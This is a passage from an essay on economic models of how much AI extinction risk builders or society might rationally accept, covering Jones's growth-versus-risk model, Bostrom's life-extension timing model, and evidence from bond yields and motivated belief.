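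A low rate should count against both. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. They had some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

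Economists have since found several ways investors could expect a boom without pushing rates up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may still want money later to buy them. A paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that fear of a survivable disaster can also lower rates, because people save for hard times.

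High interest rates are ambiguous in other ways. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because the rich will control more of its labour, and this competition alone pushes one-year rates to between 10 and 16%. Building data centres also takes a lot of borrowing. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that this borrowing was pushing American rates up, although weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect.

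The most direct evidence goes against the original prediction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In their July 2026 version, which covers releases through the end of 2025, long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was clear only around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus moving their date for general AI earlier, which suggests that good news about AI progress lowers rates.

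On a standard model, the average release either cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The extreme outcome might be extinction or an economy so abundant that nobody needs money. A future dollar is worth nothing in either case, so a bond price can't show whether investors now think extinction or abundance is less likely than before. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones and found that changes in the chance of an extreme outcome could not be the whole explanation.

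Other explanations for the fall in yields involve neither falling hopes nor falling fears. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this because the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the explanation further, finding that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI news, but low rates are weaker evidence against a boom than they looked in 2023, and bond yields are a poor guide to anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

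### When the upside changes the estimate

A builder's desires may influence their risk estimate, although the discussion so far has treated the two as separate things that outsiders can't tell apart. Tsakas describes a large literature on motivated belief, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. People overrate their own skills, and they overrate the chances of political results they favour, even when experimenters pay them for accuracy.

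A builder who hopes for cures, or for a fortune, might likewise judge AI to be safer than a disinterested person with the same evidence would. Suppose a builder's hopes for success lead them to accept a risk of up to 33%, but an impartial reading of the evidence puts the risk at 40%. They should stop. If hope lowers their estimate to 30%, however, they will build, and will sincerely report a risk of 30%. The upside then counts twice, because it raises the risk they accept and lowers their estimate of it. Asking builders for their probabilities, as Manski would, does not correct for this, because a sincere answer can still be biased.

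The experiments tested people such as drivers and voters, so they don't show how strongly, if at all, hope affects AI builders. Tsakas also warns that the bets may make some people appear to be thinking wishfully when they aren't. Suppose the wife reports a 90% chance that her husband will get well under a scoring rule, while an expert who has seen all her information says 10%. She might agree with the expert but report 90% because she would have more use for the money if he gets well. Most experimenters would say that she was deceiving herself. Motivated belief also doesn't always favour building. A researcher who has given up a career over the danger, or made one out of warning about it, has something to lose by concluding that the danger is small.

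## Charles Jones's model: how risk aversion changes the acceptable chance of extinction

If we know what someone wants, we can calculate the largest risk they ought to accept, though we can't infer a builder's limit from conduct alone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. His answers range from about 2% to 95%, depending mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people and whether AI also helps them live longer.

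### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones first imagines an AI that society can switch on and later switch off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the average American rate over the past 150 years, but each year also carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses T, the number of years the AI runs. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. People survive with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the annual risk. The survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year forever, where g is the growth rate and c₀ is consumption today.

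Let u(c) be the utility of living for a year at consumption c, and u′(c) the utility of one more dollar. Running the AI for another year adds a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a proportion g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). Society should carry on while the gain exceeds the cost, which means while

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a typical life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. Jones puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, then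 switch it off.

How rich that is depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Jones uses a standard utility function, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1. He sets the constant ū so that v equals 6 today. When γ is above 1, a year's utility stays below ū however rich a person becomes.

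Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. If γ is 1, then v = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, after four and a half years.

| γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption | Total extinction risk at 1% a year | Total extinction risk at 2% a year |
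|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 (never starts) |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 (never starts) |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 (never starts) |

Jones's model can accept a 33% chance of extinction under logarithmic utility because it sets the utility of death at zero. The Kelly gambler also has logarithmic utility but rejects any chance of ruin, because the gambler's formula treats ruin as living with no money, which is infinitely bad.

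At a risk of 2% a year, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society shuts the AI down at once whatever γ is. The AI is worth starting only if the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. If an observer knew that a builder shared all of Jones's other assumptions, the observer could infer from the decision to start that the builder's estimate was under 1.7% a year, whatever the builder's appetite for risk. But a builder who expected growth of 30% would start at any annual risk under 5%, so the observer would also need to know how much growth the builder expected.

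Jones also assumes that the economy stops growing once the AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look worse than it is. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, instead assumes that the economy then grows by 2% a year. With γ just above 1, this cuts the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15 in one version. With γ at 2, the best running time in that version is zero unless society discounts the future by more than 7% a year.

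Houlden then adds a third option, waiting while researchers make the AI safer. His original results favoured a pause only if the danger fell quickly during it and people either cared a lot about the distant future or had a γ close to 1. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code, which had returned local optima instead of the best answers overall. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where his table had shown none. When waiting is an option, a builder who won't wait might think the risk is small, or might think a pause wouldn't reduce it.

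### One decision, and the value of longer lives

In Jones's other model, society decides once, either to use the AI for ever or never to use it. Using it brings a single, immediate chance of extinction. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With it, growth is 10%, and medical advances may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. The highest acceptable risk is

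δ\* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

This is the earlier rule for p\* with no background risk, where welfare without AI is S and welfare with it is V. Jones's equations supply the values. When γ is 2, welfare is

7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g),

where m is the death rate and r, set at 1%, is the rate at which he discounts the future after allowing for births. Without AI, this comes to 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. Growth of 10% raises it to about 342, so the limit is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If the death rate halves as well, welfare is 458 and the limit is 29%.

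| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The columns for unlimited consumption describe a singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With γ at 2, infinite wealth removes the second term of the formula and leaves 7/0.02, or 350. People without AI already have 325, so infinite wealth could improve their lives by less than 8%. Longer life increases the first term, which is the ceiling on utility multiplied by the discounted number of years people have to enjoy it. If AI halved the death rate and did not raise growth, the acceptable chance of extinction would still be about 26%.

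Jones (2025), in slides titled *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, explains this by comparing extra consumption with extra years of life. People with high living standards don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they would like more years to enjoy what they have. A lower death rate can also be compared directly with extinction risk, because both are chances of dying. Wealth has to be converted into utility first, and each additional amount adds less utility. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

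Concern for future generations can raise or lower the limit. When Jones discounts the future less, the limit for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations live longer as well. He gives an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts anything. Doubling their lifespans doubles the total years of life, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. An observer therefore can't tell whether a builder's limit is low or high just from knowing that the builder cares about the distant future.

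### Running the model backwards

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at over 10%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. If a builder thinks the chance of extinction is 10% or 25% and keeps building, the highest chance that builder will accept must be at least that high. Jones's equations give the combinations of risk aversion and expected benefit that would produce such a limit.

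| What the builder expects | Consistent with building at 10% | Consistent with building at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, no medical gain | γ up to about 1.5 | γ up to about 1.1 |
| Unlimited consumption, no medical gain | γ up to about 1.8 | γ up to about 1.3 |
| 10% growth, with γ at 2 | death rate falls by 11% or more (life expectancy 112) | death rate falls by 42% or more (171) |
| 10% growth, with γ at 3 | death rate falls by 16% or more (life expectancy 120) | death rate falls by 47% or more (188) |

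A person with ordinary risk aversion could choose to build AI at a 10% chance of extinction. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) reports that researchers measure γ at about 1.5 in ordinary people. At that value, faster growth alone makes a risk just above 10% acceptable. A more cautious person would need to expect only 12 to 20 extra years of life to accept a 10% risk. To build at 25%, someone must either be nearly indifferent to risk by economists' standards or expect medicine to add 70 years or more.

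A third reason to accept a high risk is the belief that somebody else's AI might kill everyone anyway. Jones leaves this out. His model has no rivals, so q, the background risk of extinction, is zero. A builder with a γ of 2 and no hope of medical benefits will accept a 10% risk if they think the chance of a rival's AI killing everyone is about 5%, and a 25% risk if they think it is about 21%. An observer who saw only the stated risk and the decision to build couldn't tell this builder from one who hopes to live to 171.

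Even an exact value for γ would not settle the limit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions and also imagine a planner choosing for everyone. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, they find a limit of 45% when γ is 1 and 0.28% when γ is 1.5. Jones's equations, also with γ at 1.5 but with much slower growth, give a limit of about 10%.

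The gap comes mainly from how they scale utility, which they count from a bare minimum of consumption. Their results imply that people today already consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, such people have nearly all the utility that money could give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption instead of Jones's six. Jones took his six from the amounts government agencies use to value safety, so his limits look like the better guide to how real people would choose. But two builders could have the same γ, expect the same growth and still differ enormously in how much they value being alive.

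### Are founders less risk averse than other people?

Jones points out that people with different incomes should feel very differently about AI. When γ = 2, as before, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. Someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption and should accept an annual risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he suggests that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones.

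By the same reasoning, rich founders should be among the most cautious people. Someone who spends 100 times the average would accept an annual risk of only about 0.014%. If such a person builds AI despite estimating a much higher risk, the prospect of more consumption is very unlikely to be the reason, unless their γ is close to 1. They may want something that money doesn't already buy them, such as a longer life or a place in history, or they may fear their rivals.

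Jones has wondered whether AI builders have a lower γ than the average person. In his slides, next to the result that people with a γ of 1 would take a 33% risk, he added in brackets, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" In the SIEPR article, he said that if the people designing AI are very tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that the average person would refuse. Growiec and Prettner go further. They think that a few political leaders and heads of AI labs will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that these people's "public appearances and life trajectories" suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk.

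That is weak evidence, and partly circular, because we can't infer a low γ from someone's career building AI and then use it to explain that career. Both people who like risk and cautious people who overrate their chances may start companies, so founders' careers raise the same problem of separating beliefs from preferences. Founders can also try again after bankruptcy, which is impossible after extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that how people trade money between good and bad years may be a poor guide to how they would gamble with survival. A proper test would be to ask AI founders about risks to life, with the probabilities fixed in advance, and compare their answers with those of other people of similar wealth.

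### The planner's limit and the founder's

Jones's calculations describe a planner who wants the best for everyone and can decide for everyone. A founder can stop only one company, collects private rewards that the planner would ignore, and might weigh their own death far more heavily than a stranger's. The planner's limit is the highest extinction risk that a disinterested person with a given γ ought to accept, and a founder's actual limit could be well above or below it.

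Jones's planner also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. A 10% chance that everybody dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the first is worse and would accept a lower chance of extinction than his model does. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show when that feeling makes sense. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying on their own and M the yearly chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of next year by (1 − m)(1 − M), so the two dangers count equally. Someone who cares about a family that replaces its dead with new births multiplies it by 1 − M alone, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

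A selfish founder therefore fits Jones's assumption better than one who worries about the human race. The selfish founder should be eager for a longer life and consider their own death no worse if everyone else dies too. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a model on life expectancy.) A founder who thinks in terms of families or humanity gains less from longer lives, because births already replace the dead, and should accept less risk to get them.

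How the planner counts additional people matters nearly as much as γ does. harsimony supposes that AI makes everyone infinitely rich and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is then 52% if every additional person counts in full, 36% if the value of population rises only with its logarithm, and 8% if it levels off even faster. Jones's original model gives 30%. People who agree on every fact about AI could hold any of these views about population, and few builders have said which they hold.

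Jones doesn't claim to have found the right limit. He calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he chose growth of 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The table of reversed results depends on those choices. With slower growth, for instance, a builder would need a lower γ or greater medical hopes to justify the same risk. The finding that holds under most changes of input is that hopes of wealth justify only small risks for anyone with a γ of 2 or more.

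### Does safety spending reveal more?

Builders also choose how much to spend on making AI safer, and somebody who spends heavily on safety presumably takes the danger seriously. In the paper behind his slides, Jones works out what society ought to spend if it is going to develop AI anyway. Let s be the share of income that goes on safety. At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

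Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, about 180 times their annual consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income.

Risk appears in this formula only as part of a product, as the wife's belief about her husband's recovery did in her bets. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP (a country's yearly output). That figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is halved, or if the risk stays at 1% but people value life at $5 million instead of $10 million. Someone who saw a society spend 8.3% could not tell whether it thought the risk was lower or valued life less.

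Spending nothing on safety is just as ambiguous. In Jones's model, society should spend nothing if the risk is a tenth of his main estimate, or if the risk is 1% but spending does a fifth as much good as he assumes. Even someone who put the risk at 20% would spend nothing if they thought safety work was 100 times less effective than he assumes. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that in those cases either the risk is negligible or the effort would be wasted.

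On Jones's main assumptions, safety work is worth paying for only if the risk of extinction is above roughly a third of 1%, so a builder's spending on it implies a minimum risk estimate, while the decision to build implies a maximum. Both limits depend on things an observer can't see. For example, a builder who thought safety work was twice as effective would start paying for it at half the risk.

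The world spends far less on reducing the existential risk of AI than Jones concludes could be justified. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* column, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million in a year. That is 0.03% of Jones's figure of roughly $300 billion a year (about 1% of American GDP). During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If spending revealed beliefs about risk, the world would have to think AI thousands of times less dangerous than Covid. Yet the median AI researcher in the survey Jones cites put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

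In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to expect extinction grow impatient, and so have less reason to invest in anything with later benefits, including preventing extinction. They make an exception for people who believe a particular measure would lower the risk. That exception is broad, because safety spending is meant to lower the risk. Their argument is stronger when the danger comes from someone else. If a society had a 50% chance of being destroyed by a foreign AI, whatever it did about its own, it would have half as much expected future to protect. In Jones's main case, that would cut its optimal safety spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 8.3%.

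Companies have a further reason to underspend on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person and about $34 trillion to all 340 million Americans. A lab that pays for the work receives only a small part of that benefit. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says that labs don't account for the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to subsidise safety. A selfish founder who put the risk at 10% might therefore spend less on safety than a public-spirited one who put it at 1%. Some safety work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell, so a company that saw no danger could still have a large safety budget.

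## Nick Bostrom's model: how longer lives change the acceptable chance of catastrophe

In Jones's model, hopes of a longer life justify far more risk than hopes of wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model almost entirely on longer life, and his simplest calculation puts the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe at 97%. The paper shocked some of his readers, who knew him for his warnings about human extinction, which he still thinks AI could cause.

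Bostrom argues that humanity would not be safe if AI companies stopped, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He therefore objects when people who want the companies to stop accuse them of playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, since a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Instead of roulette, he prefers to compare superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation may kill them at once, but if it works they gain many years in better health.

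### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, new medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that building it kills everyone immediately, building raises life expectancy when

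(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when p is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved untreatable, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the limit would be 33%.

This is the earlier decision rule with value measured in years of life, so S is 40 and V is 1,400. S is so small because of ordinary death, so including ordinary death in the background risk, q, would count it twice.

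The general formula allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it. Someone who faces a constant death rate m can expect 1/m more years. If w₀ and w₁ are the value of a year of life without and with superintelligence, the limit is

p\* = 1 − (w₀ × m₁)/(w₁ × m₀).

If success also made each year of life twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%. The 97% limit would rise only to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%.

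Bostrom takes a person-affecting view here, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He treats everyone alive as facing the same gamble, so his formula gives the same acceptable chance of catastrophe for a builder with 40 years left who cares only about their own life as for one who cares equally about all eight billion people. An observer could not tell from what the builders built which of them was selfish.

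### How age, patience and caution change the limit

How long people have left to live varies widely around the average of 40 years, so the table shows the limit for people with 10, 40 and 60 years left. Its last column discounts the future by 3% a year, which makes a year of life 23 years from now count half as much as this year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Success adds 20 years | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
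|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 99% | 76% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% | 34% |

Suppose two builders both put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and both expect success to add 20 years to their lives. The one with 10 years left to live gains life expectancy by building, while the one with 60 years left loses it. If they instead expect 1,400 years and don't discount future years, they will both build, because the gain is so large that their difference in age hardly matters.

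Discounting makes age matter again because it reduces the value of success. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as stopping, instead of 35 times as good.

Illness and hardship have the same effect as age. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A builder with an undisclosed serious illness could accept a much higher chance of catastrophe than healthy colleagues who share their risk estimate. Age and health don't fully determine what a builder would accept, because an old person may want a delay for the sake of a grandchild, and a young one may want to hurry for the sake of a parent. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out across society, but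 they may not for an individual builder.

Expecting ordinary medicine to extend lives lowers the acceptable risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects to live another 200 years without superintelligence, and who discounts at 3%, should accept a risk of only 12%, compared with 44% for someone who expects 40 years. Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, which is a serious gap because his paper is about how long to wait.

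People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom models this with a curve like Jones's, but for length of life instead of consumption, and takes a γ of 0.26 from health economics. With no discounting, that lowers the 97% limit only to 93%. But a person with that γ would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which seems high. Someone who would accept at most 10% for the same gain has a γ of about 0.85, and their limit for 1,400 years is about 42%.

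### When waiting for safety pays

A builder can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, as a heart patient might wait for a better surgeon. But people go on dying while the builder waits.

Suppose a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points. The person might die before the launch, but an immediate launch would have only a 50% chance of working, so that possibility lowers their chance of benefiting by about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. If the risk is 10%, waiting gains 1 point and loses 2.25, so launching now is better. The gain and loss are about equal when the risk is 20%.

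In Bostrom's exact version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + d),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year) and d is the discount rate. With no discounting, this comes to 19% for someone with 40 years left, 48% for someone with 10 and 13% for someone with 60. If the oldest and youngest of these people both thought today's risk was 30%, the oldest would launch immediately and the youngest would wait about eight years.

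The next table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a person with 40 years left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20%, no discounting | Risk now 20%, discounted at 3% | Risk now 50%, no discounting | Risk now 50%, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29 years |
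| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting gains little if progress is slow and the risk is soon low if progress is very fast. Discounting matters most when progress is slow. With a risk of 50% and no progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching, because the highest acceptable risk with discounting is 44%.

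Impatience can also shorten the best wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If success would make people live longer but no better, raising the discount rate, which represents impatience, from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If success would also make each year twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life. An observer therefore can't predict from a builder's impatience alone whether the builder will rush or delay.

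### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Until somebody can build a superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once one exists, they can test it, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the research. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next year. This cuts the risk by nearly half in about 16 months, while five years of earlier work at 5% a year would cut it by less than a quarter.

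So time is worth more after the capability arrives than before. Suppose the risk today is 50%, the capability is five years away, and yearly progress until then is 5%. The best pause after it arrives is then 1.3 years. If the builder could also shorten the five-year wait, the best plan would be to skip it entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. These results assume a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success and a γ of 0.26. At a starting risk of 80%, the best plan is to wait the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

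Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until the capability arrived, a builder who followed it would look the same as one who saw no danger. Even then, the length of the pause would depend on what the builder learned. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the average wait rises from 3.9 years to 5.1 in one scenario and falls from 6.3 to 4.2 in another. This is because launching early is justified if the system passes the tests, and waiting is justified if it fails.

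The plan also requires a builder that can stop. Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions. This kind needs no new regulator, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3 years in the example. He also lists many ways pauses could backfire, such as by driving research to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

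### Leaving out future generations

The model gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If someone in the year 1400 had offered humanity a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing them all, then under the simplest model, people with 40 years left should have drunk it.

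Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. He argued to the reader that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

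The reader seems to be right, and the difference greatly changes the limit. Suppose a builder values humanity's future after the present generation as much as 1,400 extra years for everyone now alive, and thinks only extinction would destroy it. Adding 1,400 years to both sides of the comparison lowers the limit from 97% to 49%. If the builder values that future ten times as much, the limit is 9%.

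Binder's simpler 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, shows how far self-interest can raise the acceptable risk. An impartial chooser in the model wants only to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with a safe superintelligence. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to other causes of extinction. If those causes carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the impartial chooser should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Self-interested people would use their own yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's, and if that chance is 2.5%, they should launch when the AI risk is about 19%. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch at about 9%.

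Binder concludes that safety research could lead a self-interested builder to launch AI sooner than is best for humanity. Suppose the AI risk is 30% and a new technique cuts it to 15%. A self-interested builder who had been waiting would now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* attributes such conflicts in general to the fact that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, which is also the reason Jones gave for low safety spending.

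### A gamble that kills most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, as in Jones's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in either case. The simple model counts both bargains as gains, because the average lifespan rises from 40 years to 42. A critic on LessWrong argued that almost everyone would find the second horrifying. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants.

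Bostrom replied that he had not meant to present 97% as an "acceptable" risk. On its assumptions, the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%. It ignores how gains and losses are distributed, among other things, which is why he went on to more elaborate models. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. And a lottery with equal chances would still leave people with very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself.

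These replies answer the objection to the 97% figure better than they answer the general objection. In the version with discounting, better lives and a γ of 0.26, a builder who starts with a risk of 80% that falls by 10% a year should launch when the risk reaches 21%. The critic can then repeat the argument about the certain death of one person in five. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also less useful to the builders, since they would launch the technology themselves.

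### What people want besides a longer life

Other readers objected that people want more than years of good life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's gambles. If someone asked them what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would take for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to settle the point.

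Häggström's point about consent also applies to the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon asks the patient first. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient who makes the final decision may still want an analysis of the trade-offs, and that people can analyse the choice about AI without settling who should make it. He conceded that readers might plausibly quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI. Häggström fears this, and worries in particular that Dario Amodei will take the paper as encouragement.

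The model also sets the value of a catastrophe at zero, although some readers fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a catastrophe were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. But 97% is a limit on the chance of extinction, and Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the acceptable chance of building such an AI could be even higher, plausibly 100%. A builder's p(doom) is therefore hard to compare with any limit unless the builder defines doom.

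### Building at a very high estimate

In Bostrom's model, someone could expect doom as strongly as Yudkowsky and Soares's engineer does, have full control over whether to build, and still build, even without rivals to fear or money to gain. Someone with 40 years left who doesn't discount future years could consistently build at an estimated 50% chance of doom if they expected success to give them more than 80 years, and at 90% if they expected more than 400.

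But they would have to be unusually patient. At a discount rate of 3%, even living for ever would justify a risk of only 45%. At that rate, a 90% risk would be justified only if life after success were also more than five times as good as it is now. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% and builds AI for the sake of longer life must therefore care a lot about distant years or expect life to become much better, and must care little about unborn generations.

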